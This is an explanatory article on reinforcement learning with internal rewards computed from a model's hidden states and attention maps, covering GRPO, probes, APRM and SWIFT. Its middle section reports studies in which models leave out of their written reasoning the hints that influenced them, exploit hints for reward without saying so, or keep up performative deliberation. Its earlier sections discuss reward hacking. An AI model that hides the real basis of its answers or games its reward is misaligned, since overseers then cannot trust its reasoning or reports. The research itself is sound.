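# Rewarding a language model's hidden states and attention maps in reinforcement learning

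## How reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model, and what can be read inside it

An internal reward is a training signal computed from a language model's own activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an answer. Researchers use such rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. In mathematics and programming, the usual score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward aims to reflect the quality of the reasoning, and it usually comes from a separate model that grades the written steps. An internal reward can serve the same aim using hidden states and attention maps, which never appear in the text. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) presents the Attention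 Process Reward Model (APRM), an internal reward that uses both.

### One training update

The language model being trained is called the policy. It receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A complete answer, including its reasoning, is called a rollout. A verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the known solution, returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm uses these scores to update the policy's weights.

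Much of the research on internal rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for this, an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward a partly written answer will earn, and judges the answer against that prediction. GRPO does without the second network, which saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. It judges each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The policy samples a group of G rollouts, the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

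$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result is the advantage of rollout i, the number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that rollout's probability.

Suppose the policy samples four rollouts and the verifier returns 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one of the four had been correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving the success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. When all four succeed or all four fail, every difference is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a very small constant in its version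 of the formula to prevent division by zero in such cases.

For each token in each rollout, the algorithm divides the token's probability under the updated policy by its probability when it was sampled. It then updates the policy to increase this ratio times the advantage, averaged over tokens and rollouts. This makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule removes any further gain once the ratio has moved past a set distance from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, which keeps one batch of rollouts from changing the policy too much. Many versions also penalise drift away from a reference model. DeepSeek's own run sampled 64 rollouts per question and made a single update after each round of sampling.

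Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. In the example above, the algebraic step that solved the problem gets +1, and so do the word "therefore" and any harmless mistake. This may be tolerable for a short school problem of about 500 tokens. But on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American secondary-school students, DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens per answer on average, and a single correct-or-incorrect judgement has to cover all of them. The 23,000 figure comes from *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how researchers divide credit among the parts of an answer.

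Process rewards are the older remedy. In the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a reward model scores the end of every reasoning step, and the algorithm normalises those scores across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If the three steps of a rollout have normalised scores of +0.5, −1.0 and +0.2, tokens in the first step get −0.3, tokens in the second −0.8 and tokens in the third +0.2. The bad second step therefore lowers the advantage of tokens in the first step but not the third. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version outperformed outcome rewards on two mathematics benchmarks. *RLFR* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that intermediate steps are costly to annotate, and that the solutions a process reward model learned from differ from those the policy writes during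 training. Its flow-reward method instead rewards hidden states that fit a learned distribution of good solutions.

### Hidden states and attention maps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a vector called the hidden state, typically a few thousand numbers long. In the early layers this vector mostly reflects the token itself, and in later layers it increasingly reflects the context. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

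Context enters through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and for a text of T tokens each head computes an attention map A, a table with T rows and T columns. The entry in row t and column s is the weight that token t places on token s. As Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, set out, the weights in each row sum to 1, and a token places no weight on tokens that come after it. A map for three tokens might look like this:

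| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The head gives token 3 a mixture of information, half of it from token 1. A row therefore shows where one token's information came from, and a column shows how heavily later tokens drew on an earlier one.

The software that generates rollouts normally keeps neither the full attention maps nor most of the hidden states. Both are easy to recover by running the prompt and finished answer through the model again, in a single pass that processes all positions together. Because no token draws on later ones, the activations at each position depend on the same preceding tokens as they did during generation. The recomputed activations closely match the originals, but Zhang's survey warns that feeding text back in is not equivalent to resuming the exact state at generation,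 and that the difference can add noise to estimates of a token's credit.

Attention maps take far more storage than hidden states. A map for 1,000 tokens has a million entries, and one for 23,000 tokens has 529 million, or about a gigabyte at two bytes per entry. A model with 36 layers and 32 heads per layer produces 1,152 such maps for one answer, which take more than a terabyte. The hidden states of one layer for the same answer, at 2,560 numbers per token, need about 0.12 gigabytes, and they grow only in proportion to length. Training software uses flash attention, a routine that never stores the full maps. Li and colleagues therefore keep an extra copy of the policy in an ordinary implementation, copy the new weights into it after each update, and record maps from just five layers in the middle third of the network.

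In *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the extra pass and the calculations on the attention maps together added between 2.1% and 4.5% to the time of a training step. On an 8-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, that was 11 seconds on a step of 275 seconds. The increase is small because generation already needs a separate pass for every token. The measurements stop well short of 23,000 tokens, however, and Dong and colleagues expect noisier maps in very long texts.

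### Probes and measures of success

A hidden state is a list of numbers with no labels attached. The standard tool for extracting something from it is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property, such as correctness, from hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds the products together with a constant, and squeezes the result into a probability:

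$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

To train a correctness probe, a researcher collects hidden states from many rollouts, labels each with the verifier's 1 or 0, and fits w and b without changing the language model. Some probes are slightly larger, such as the two-layer network in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026). *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites a result by Guo and colleagues in which even a linear probe predicted reward nearly as well as a full reward model.

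A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) explain in *Features as Rewards* that showing use requires an intervention, in which researchers alter the representation and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. The team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and its feature-reward method uses probes as rewards for factual claims.

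The first test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, which is how often the model scores a correct rollout above an incorrect one for the same question. Suppose two correct rollouts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four correct-incorrect pairs are in the right order, so ranking accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for random scores. Rollouts are labeled by their final answers, so a reward model could rank well by predicting which answers are correct, without measuring the quality of the reasoning.

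Han and colleagues sample eight answers per problem from the trained policy. They report avg@8, the share of all sampled answers that are correct, and pass@8, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the eight. If a policy answers one of two problems correctly all eight times and the other only once, its avg@8 is 56% and its pass@8 is 100%. Without that single correct answer to the second problem, both would be 50%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one more solved problem raises pass@8 by 3.3 points, while one more correct answer among the 240 samples raises avg@8 by 0.4 points.

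Training can also raise one of the two figures without raising the other. When DeepSeek compared its model before and after reinforcement learning, accuracy by majority vote over many samples went up, but the share of problems with at least one correct sample did not. The researchers concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but had not added to its fundamental abilities.

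Any reward also carries a risk of reward hacking, in which the policy raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. The risk is small when a program checks a number against an answer key, but larger with a learned reward model, because the model only approximates the judgement it learned from. Prasad and colleagues note that a large reward model can fit a limited set of examples in many ways, some of which fail on new answers. They see the simplicity of probes as a partial protection. Reward models also go out of date as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model on fresh rollouts, with 10% of older data mixed in.

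### Confidence rewards

Internal rewards are easy to confuse with confidence rewards, which use only the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their approach "reinforcement learning from internal feedback", and *No Free Lunch* (2025) lists several related rewards under that label. Zhao and colleagues drop the verifier from GRPO and put a quantity called self-certainty in its place. At each position they measure how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, and they average the result over the answer:

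$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

T is the number of tokens in the answer alone, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, p_t is the model's distribution at position t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities of 0.25 score 0, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 2.1. The score is the same whether the token with probability 0.97 is right or wrong.

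A 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, before training. It reached 61.2% when trained on self-certainty and 63.6% when trained with a verifier instead. But *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that over longer training, rewards of this type first help and then collapse.

The families overlap somewhat, since next-token probabilities are computed from the last layer's hidden state. But a confidence reward reduces those probabilities to a measure of the model's confidence in its next token, while a probe or a reward model like APRM can pick up any pattern in the activations that separates correct from incorrect rollouts in its training data.

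### Three design questions

Methods that use activations in training differ in what they read, which model they read it from, and how they use the resulting score in the update.

| Method | What it reads | Whose activations | How the score enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRM (Han and colleagues) | Hidden states and attention maps | Current policy | Added to the advantage of the whole rollout |
| Flow-reward method (Zhang and colleagues) | Hidden states | Current policy | Added to the advantage, token by token |
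| Attention weighting (Li and colleagues; Dong and colleagues) | Attention maps | Current policy | Multiplies the advantage of selected tokens |
| Feature-reward method (Prasad and colleagues) | Hidden states | Frozen base model | Multiplied with other reward terms |

The reward can be computed from the activations of a frozen copy of the model or from those of the current policy. A frozen copy's weights stay fixed while the policy trains, so it processes the same text in the same way throughout, and the policy can raise its score only by writing something different. But the activations then come from a network that did not write the answer. The current policy's activations are closer to the computation behind the text, but the same sentence can produce different hidden states after an update, and so a different score.

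How the score is combined with the advantage determines how far it can override the verifier. If an incorrect rollout has an advantage of −1, multiplying by 1.5 at selected tokens gives −1.5 there, so the update still discourages the whole rollout, but more strongly at those tokens. Adding 0.3 instead gives −0.7, and adding more than 1 makes the advantage positive, which would make the policy more likely to repeat a wrong answer. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses the policy's hidden states without changing the reward. A small estimator predicts the expected reward from them, and the algorithm subtracts this prediction as a baseline, as GRPO does with the group mean.

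## Why the text of an answer may not be enough to judge the reasoning

A process reward that grades written steps assumes that those steps produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually carried out. If the model reached its answer another way, a grader given only the text rewards steps that contributed little to it. Han and colleagues give this as their reason for scoring activations and support it with two mathematical propositions.

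### Evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful

Most of the evidence comes from tests with planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The best-known test of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025), added six types of hint to questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

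Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on outcome rewards made the reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When a model learned in training to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another contained a fake answer key, and another was a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. The hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. It also varied by hint and was 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer and 79.4% for an answer obtained through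 unauthorised access.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice the 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model since then, and the judge's broader definition of acknowledgement. The same model scored 94.8% with a second classifier, which searched for key phrases and passed only unclear cases to a panel of judges. Any single rate therefore depends as much on the test as on the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, though they regard any notable amount of it as dangerous.

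Models can also give unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. In an experiment from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and gave the show's popularity as a reason. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

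Mathematical examples are closer to what process rewards have to grade. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment. They also recount a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found some features that worked like a lookup table for sums of about that size and others that calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digits and carrying. A grader that reads only the text could catch the wrong hypotenuse, but it would find nothing wrong with the account of the addition.

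In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared text and hidden states directly. They cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and used three methods to predict which of four options it would eventually choose. The first was a probe that used the hidden states up to the cut. The second, forced answering, made the model answer immediately. The third was a text monitor, another language model that read the partial reasoning and reported whether it had settled on an option.

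On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the beginning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measure the mismatch between the probe and the monitor by how differently their accuracy changes as the reasoning proceeds. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the other large model they tested, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

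Reasoning is called "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing after a probe can already read its answer from its hidden states. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the first step, yet the model went through all four options three times. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 whenever the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its MMLU accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. Some of the written hesitation did seem to reflect real uncertainty, however, because backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations were less than half as common per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout.

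The text may have contained the information before the monitor began choosing an option. The monitor's instructions let it answer "N/A" until the reasoning pointed to an option, which discouraged it from working out the question itself. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. Competition mathematics problems, the usual training material for internal rewards, probably have more in common with GPQA-Diamond than with questions that mostly test recall. The problem may therefore be smaller for this kind of training than the hint experiments suggest.

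A reward model trained on correctness may also fail to detect unfaithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct. The correctness labels used to train APRM therefore provide little information about whether a rollout's written steps match the model's computation.

### Textual reward aliasing

Han and colleagues use the term textual reward aliasing for cases where different internal processes produce indistinguishable text and so earn the same reward. Their first proposition, which concerns a single attention head, is meant to show that this can happen.

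For each token, the head computes a value vector, which holds the information that other tokens can take from it. The matrix V stacks these vectors, one row per token, and the head's output is the attention map times this matrix:

$$C = AV$$

According to the proposition, if the rank of [V, 1] (V with an extra column of ones) is less than the number of tokens T, there is another valid attention map A′ with A′V = AV. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns.

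Take three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the last token's attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and compare them with 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3:

$$0.5\cdot 1 + 0.3\cdot 2 + 0.2\cdot 3 = 1.7$$

$$0.6\cdot 1 + 0.1\cdot 2 + 0.3\cdot 3 = 1.7$$

Both rows are valid, since their weights are positive and sum to 1, and both give an output of 1.7. The second row is the first plus 0.1 times the vector u = (1, −2, 1). The entries of u sum to zero, so adding a multiple of u leaves the total weight at 1. Multiplying each entry by its value and summing also gives zero (1 − 4 + 3), so the output doesn't change. Any positive multiple below 0.15 works, because the middle weight reaches zero at 0.15.

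The general proof follows the same steps. A suitable u has T entries, which must sum to zero and satisfy one equation for each number in a value vector. A nonzero solution always exists when there are more tokens than equations. If value vectors have 64 numbers, there are 65 equations, so a solution exists for any text longer than 65 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the last row can change in at least 935 independent directions. Han and colleagues change only the last row because the last token can attend to every position. The weights in that row are all positive, and adding a small enough multiple of u keeps them positive.

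The algebra is correct, but it does not show that the reasoning differed. The rest of the network receives the head's output C but not A. If C is the same, every later hidden state is the same, and so are the next-token probabilities. In the example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have the same effect on the rest of the network as weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The proof also doesn't show that the model would ever produce the changed map, only that the map would be valid.

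Brunner, Liu and colleagues published essentially the same proof seven years earlier, in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), but drew nearly the opposite lesson, that attention maps should not be interpreted directly. They split each map into a part that affects the output, which they call effective attention, and a part that cancels out. In BERT, an older language model with 64-number value vectors, the raw and effective maps were identical for texts under 64 tokens and became less alike as texts grew longer. The raw maps showed heavy attention to a separator token in the middle layers, but this peak disappeared from the effective maps because it did not affect the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) also treats the ambiguity as a real problem for relatively long inputs.

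This is a problem for APRM, which averages the raw attention maps over heads and several layers, then multiplies the result by the final hidden states instead of V. A change in attention that leaves AV the same can therefore still change APRM's result. If the three tokens had final hidden states of 4, 0 and 1, the original row would give 2.2 and the changed row 2.7, although the model's own computation was identical. Taken alone, the proposition is at least as good a reason to distrust raw attention maps as to reward them.

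An internal reward also cannot distinguish two rollouts from the same policy that have the same prompt and text. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, and attention maps come from the same computation. The two rollouts therefore get the same score, apart from rounding, as they would from a text grader that scores consistently.

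Real aliasing, where identical text comes with different internal states, would need two sets of weights, such as the policy's before and after an update. But GRPO samples each group of rollouts from a single version of the policy, so rollouts in a group that differ in internal score also differ in text.

### The information-gain proposition

The second proposition is that internal states add information about the quality of the reasoning. Han and colleagues write Q for process quality, X for the prompt, Z for the hidden states and attention maps, and B for behavioural signals, meaning anything computed from the prompt and the text. They claim that

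$$I(Q; Z \mid X, B) > 0$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Q for someone who already knows X and B.

The proof imagines an ideal predictor of Q that pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. With X and B alone, its lowest possible average penalty is the entropy H(Q | X, B), a measure of the remaining uncertainty. With Z as well, the lowest penalty is H(Q | X, B, Z). The difference is the information gain:

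$$H(Q \mid X, B) - H(Q \mid X, B, Z) = I(Q; Z \mid X, B) \ge 0$$

The proof shows that extra information cannot hurt an ideal predictor, but the gain is above zero only if Z still helps to predict Q once X and B are known. The proof doesn't establish this, so Han and colleagues rely on a regression in which B consists of correctness and the logarithm of the answer's length.

Whether the hidden states add information depends on the choice of B. Suppose a policy writes four correct answers to one problem, each 400 tokens long. Two use sound reasoning, and two contain a serious error but reach the right number by luck. If B is only correctness and length, which are the same for all four, one bit of uncertainty remains about whether an answer is sound or lucky. The hidden states remove that bit if they separate the two kinds. But the four texts are different, and a careful reader could separate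 them too, so if B is the full text, no uncertainty remains for the hidden states to remove.

The same holds for any definition of quality. For fixed weights, Z is a function of the prompt and the text Y, so an ideal predictor that has both gains nothing from Z:

$$I(Q; Z \mid X, Y) = 0$$

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost all possible weights, different texts give different hidden states at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this property. Billions of comparisons across six models found no two texts with the same state, and the paper's algorithm reconstructed the exact text from the hidden states at every position. In principle, then, the text and the hidden states each determine the other.

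The proposition can therefore hold only when B leaves out part of the text. Correctness and length leave out nearly all of it. A text-based process reward model's single score also leaves out a great deal. Internal states could well add something to that score, but so could a better reader of the same text. In Han and colleagues' test, Q is a rating from a language model that is given the written solution but none of the activations, so everything in the rating is available from the text, the question and the reference answer.

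### Information that a small scorer can use

The best reply to this objection is that ideal predictors do not exist. Mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to get an answer out of the data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. An encrypted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted one, because unlimited computation could break the code, but a reader who cannot break it can use only the decrypted message.

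Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. If $\mathcal{F}$ is that set and R is what the predictor receives, the remaining uncertainty about Q is the lowest average penalty that any member can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{F}}(Q \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Q)\right]$$

Here f[R](Q) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true value of Q after seeing R. If every possible predictor is allowed, the formula gives ordinary entropy. When the choice of predictors is limited, processing the data first can lower this entropy. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing adds no information and only makes existing information easier to use.

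Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the measure to information beyond a baseline. With the text Y as the baseline, the second proposition becomes

$$H_{\mathcal{F}}(Q \mid X, Y) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(Q \mid X, Y, Z) > 0$$

Hidden states can help a scorer judge reasoning even if the text contains the same information, because they can make that information easier to use. Hewitt and colleagues point out that giving every sentence its own number would preserve all the information in a set of sentences, but a simple classifier could do little with those numbers. APRM has about 46 million parameters, while the policies it scores have between 1.7 and 4 billion. A scorer that small could hardly reconstruct the policy's computation from the tokens, but it can use the results if it receives them directly.

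The evidence on unfaithful reasoning fits this version better than it fits aliasing. In *Reasoning Theater*, the prompt and the model's weights settled many of the MMLU answers early on. Anyone able to run the model could discover this, as the paper did with forced answering, but a small classifier that sees only the text probably could not.

Several experiments have compared probes with classifiers that see only text. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, predicted whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem was correct. They trained the same kind of small classifier on either the model's hidden states or BERT's representation of the text. Half of the solutions were correct, so guessing would give 50%. With the complete solution available, the accuracies were:

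| Problems | Llama-3.1-8B: text | Llama-3.1-8B: hidden states | Mistral-7B: text | Mistral-7B: hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 50.6% | 69.4% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Olympiad | 66.9% | 75.9% | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| Chinese school exams | 62.4% | 70.9% | 68.5% | 71.4% |

Hidden states did better in all six comparisons. But on the Olympiad problems, the Llama probe was already 76.4% accurate before the model started writing its answer. At that point, the probe's predictions could only be based on the question, perhaps on its difficulty. A problem's difficulty does not help to rank different answers to it.

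*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe on the first reasoning step of a 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84, while a text classifier reached 0.59. The paper concludes that the model conceals errors it has detected. But the text classifier uses weighted word counts and cannot check a calculation. Its low score shows that the signal is not in the choice of words, but a better reader might still find it in the text.

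Even word counts do well on some tasks. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise the type of operation in a passage of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts. Classifiers using hidden states did better overall on all three models. But word counts were slightly better on one of the two measures for recognising when a model breaks a problem into parts, because models use stock phrases when they do this.

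Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a much stronger text reader, a language model fine-tuned for the task. The task was to predict from the first 48 tokens whether the policy, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token, would solve a synthetic logic problem. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758 and a ranking accuracy of 74% on 73 pairs. The fine-tuned language model, reading the same tokens, did about as well on both measures.

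Kirin's result comes from one small model and one artificial task, but it suggests that much of the advantage of hidden states disappears when the text reader is good enough. Hidden states still have a practical advantage, because the policy has already computed them and a small scorer can use them without a second large model to read the text. Hewitt and colleagues' method can directly test whether hidden states also add information beyond a baseline, by comparing a classifier trained on the baseline alone with one trained on the baseline plus the hidden states. For APRM, a demanding baseline would be a capable language model's reading of the whole answer, rather than correctness and length.

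## Scoring an answer from the hidden states behind it

The simplest internal reward models use only hidden states and reduce them to one score per answer. Researchers usually test them with best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N answers to a problem and the highest-scoring one is used as the final answer. If this raises accuracy, the score is good for picking correct answers from a fixed set, but it may still be a poor training target.

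Best-of-N can only return an answer the model has already written. In reinforcement learning, the score must also resist reward hacking and keep working as updates change the hidden states. When training already uses a verifier to identify correct rollouts, a score that only predicts correctness would largely duplicate the verifier. Researchers at Stanford have trained a policy directly on a correctness probe, which is a much harder test of the probe than best-of-N.

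### SWIFT

*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique), called ELHSR in an earlier version of the paper. The researchers first checked whether a simple classifier could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer 3,000 problems from MATH, the larger collection behind MATH500. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in an answer, compressed the average to 50 numbers and fitted a linear classifier. Its accuracy on held-out answers was about 80% at every layer. In later tests the same model solved 47.2% of MATH problems on a single try, so a classifier that always answered "incorrect" would be right about 53% of the time.

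As in the tests by Afzal and colleagues, part of that 80% may come from recognising hard problems. Oddly, early layers also did as well as late ones. The average of the early hidden states is roughly a summary of the words and symbols in the answer, so some of the signal may be fairly superficial.

SWIFT replaces the plain average with a weighted one and uses all the layers together. For each token t, it joins the hidden states from every layer end to end into one long vector h_t. For Llama-3.1-8B these are 33 vectors (32 layers plus the initial embedding) of 4,096 numbers each, or 135,168 numbers in total. One linear map turns the long vector into two numbers, a raw gate and a token reward:

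$$\begin{pmatrix} \tilde g_t \\ r_t \end{pmatrix} = W h_t + b$$

The gate itself is g_t = σ(g̃_t), a value between 0 and 1. The score of the whole answer is the average of the token rewards, weighted by the gates:

$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

An answer with three tokens might work out like this:

| Token | Raw gate | Gate | Token reward | Gate × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
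| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −2.2 | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 |

The last column adds up to 1.8 and the gates add up to 1.5, so the score is 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2. A plain average of the three token rewards would have been −0.67. The score is positive because, with the gates, the first token outweighs the other two.

Training fits W and b as in a probe, with a binary cross-entropy loss over M rollouts, where y_i is the correctness label, 1 or 0:

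$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[y_i \log \sigma(R_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(R_i)\big)\Big]$$

A score of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.77 that the answer is correct. The loss is 0.26 if it is correct and 1.46 if it is not. Guo and colleagues used 6,000 problems from each dataset with eight rollouts per problem, and trained a separate scorer for each language model. The scorers have 180,000 to 300,000 parameters, while the text reward models they were compared with have 6.7 to 13 billion.

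On a single try, the three language models solved an average of 45.7% of the MATH test problems. Using SWIFT to choose among 4, 16 or 64 answers raised this to 57.5%, averaged over the models and the three answer counts. The best of six existing text reward models, Skywork-Reward, reached 52.9%. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the six, EurusRM-7B, on the same rollouts they used for SWIFT.

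| Problems | SWIFT | Best existing text reward model | EurusRM-7B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5% | 52.9% | 51.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.0% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 72.8% | 70.2% | 67.9% |
| Code comprehension | 71.7% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8% | 73.8% | 77.8% |

The last column is the fairest comparison. The existing reward models may not have been trained on answers from the language models being tested, while SWIFT was trained on answers from the same model to the same kind of problem. Fine-tuning the existing reward models removes most of that advantage. They then score nearly as well as SWIFT on GSM8K, but SWIFT is still clearly ahead on MATH and code. The fine-tuning changed the reward models only slightly (it used LoRA with a very low rank of 4), so a fully retrained text model might have done better. Each test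 set has 500 problems, so the sampling error of a single accuracy figure is about two points.

Some of the text reward models did worse when they had more answers to choose from. On AQuA, Ministral-8B was right 56.6% of the time on a single try. When EurusRM-7B chose among its answers, accuracy was 48.4% with 4 answers, 34.6% with 16 and 27.2% with 64. A larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model scores very highly. When SWIFT chose instead, accuracy was 75.2%, 75.8% and 78.0%. On MATH, SWIFT's accuracy dropped only once, by one point, when the number of answers from the smallest model rose from 16 to 64. These results are encouraging, but choosing among 64 answers optimizes against a score far less than thousands of policy updates do.

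### Where SWIFT's signal comes from

Removing the gate lowered the MATH average from 57.5% to 54.8%. Without the gate, SWIFT is a linear probe on the average hidden state, which still did better than the best text reward model. Using fewer layers had less effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, a version that used only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 averaged 74.5% on the three mathematics datasets, against 74.6% for all layers.

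The choice of loss had a modest effect too. A loss that compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, instead of judging each separately, led to a score of 57.0% on MATH, compared with 55.1% and 54.4% for two other losses.

In a more revealing test, the scorer received only the model's logits, the raw numbers that are converted into next-token probabilities. Its accuracy was 52.8% on MATH, almost the same as Skywork-Reward's, and 69.9% on AQuA, compared with 72.8% when it used hidden states. This suggests that a good deal of the information SWIFT uses is also available in the model's next-token predictions, though the hidden states add some. But unlike a confidence reward such as self-certainty, the logits version learns from labelled answers.

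Guo and colleagues also published nine answers with the strongest token contributions marked. In one, a model calculates how long Carla needs to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. A restart interrupts the download at 40% and takes 20 minutes, and she then has to start over. The correct answer is 160 minutes, but the model adds only the time for the remaining 60%, not for the whole file, and gets 100. The largest negative contribution in the steps containing this mistake is −1.72, compared with −10.55 for the wrong total and −18.69 for the end-of-turn marker.

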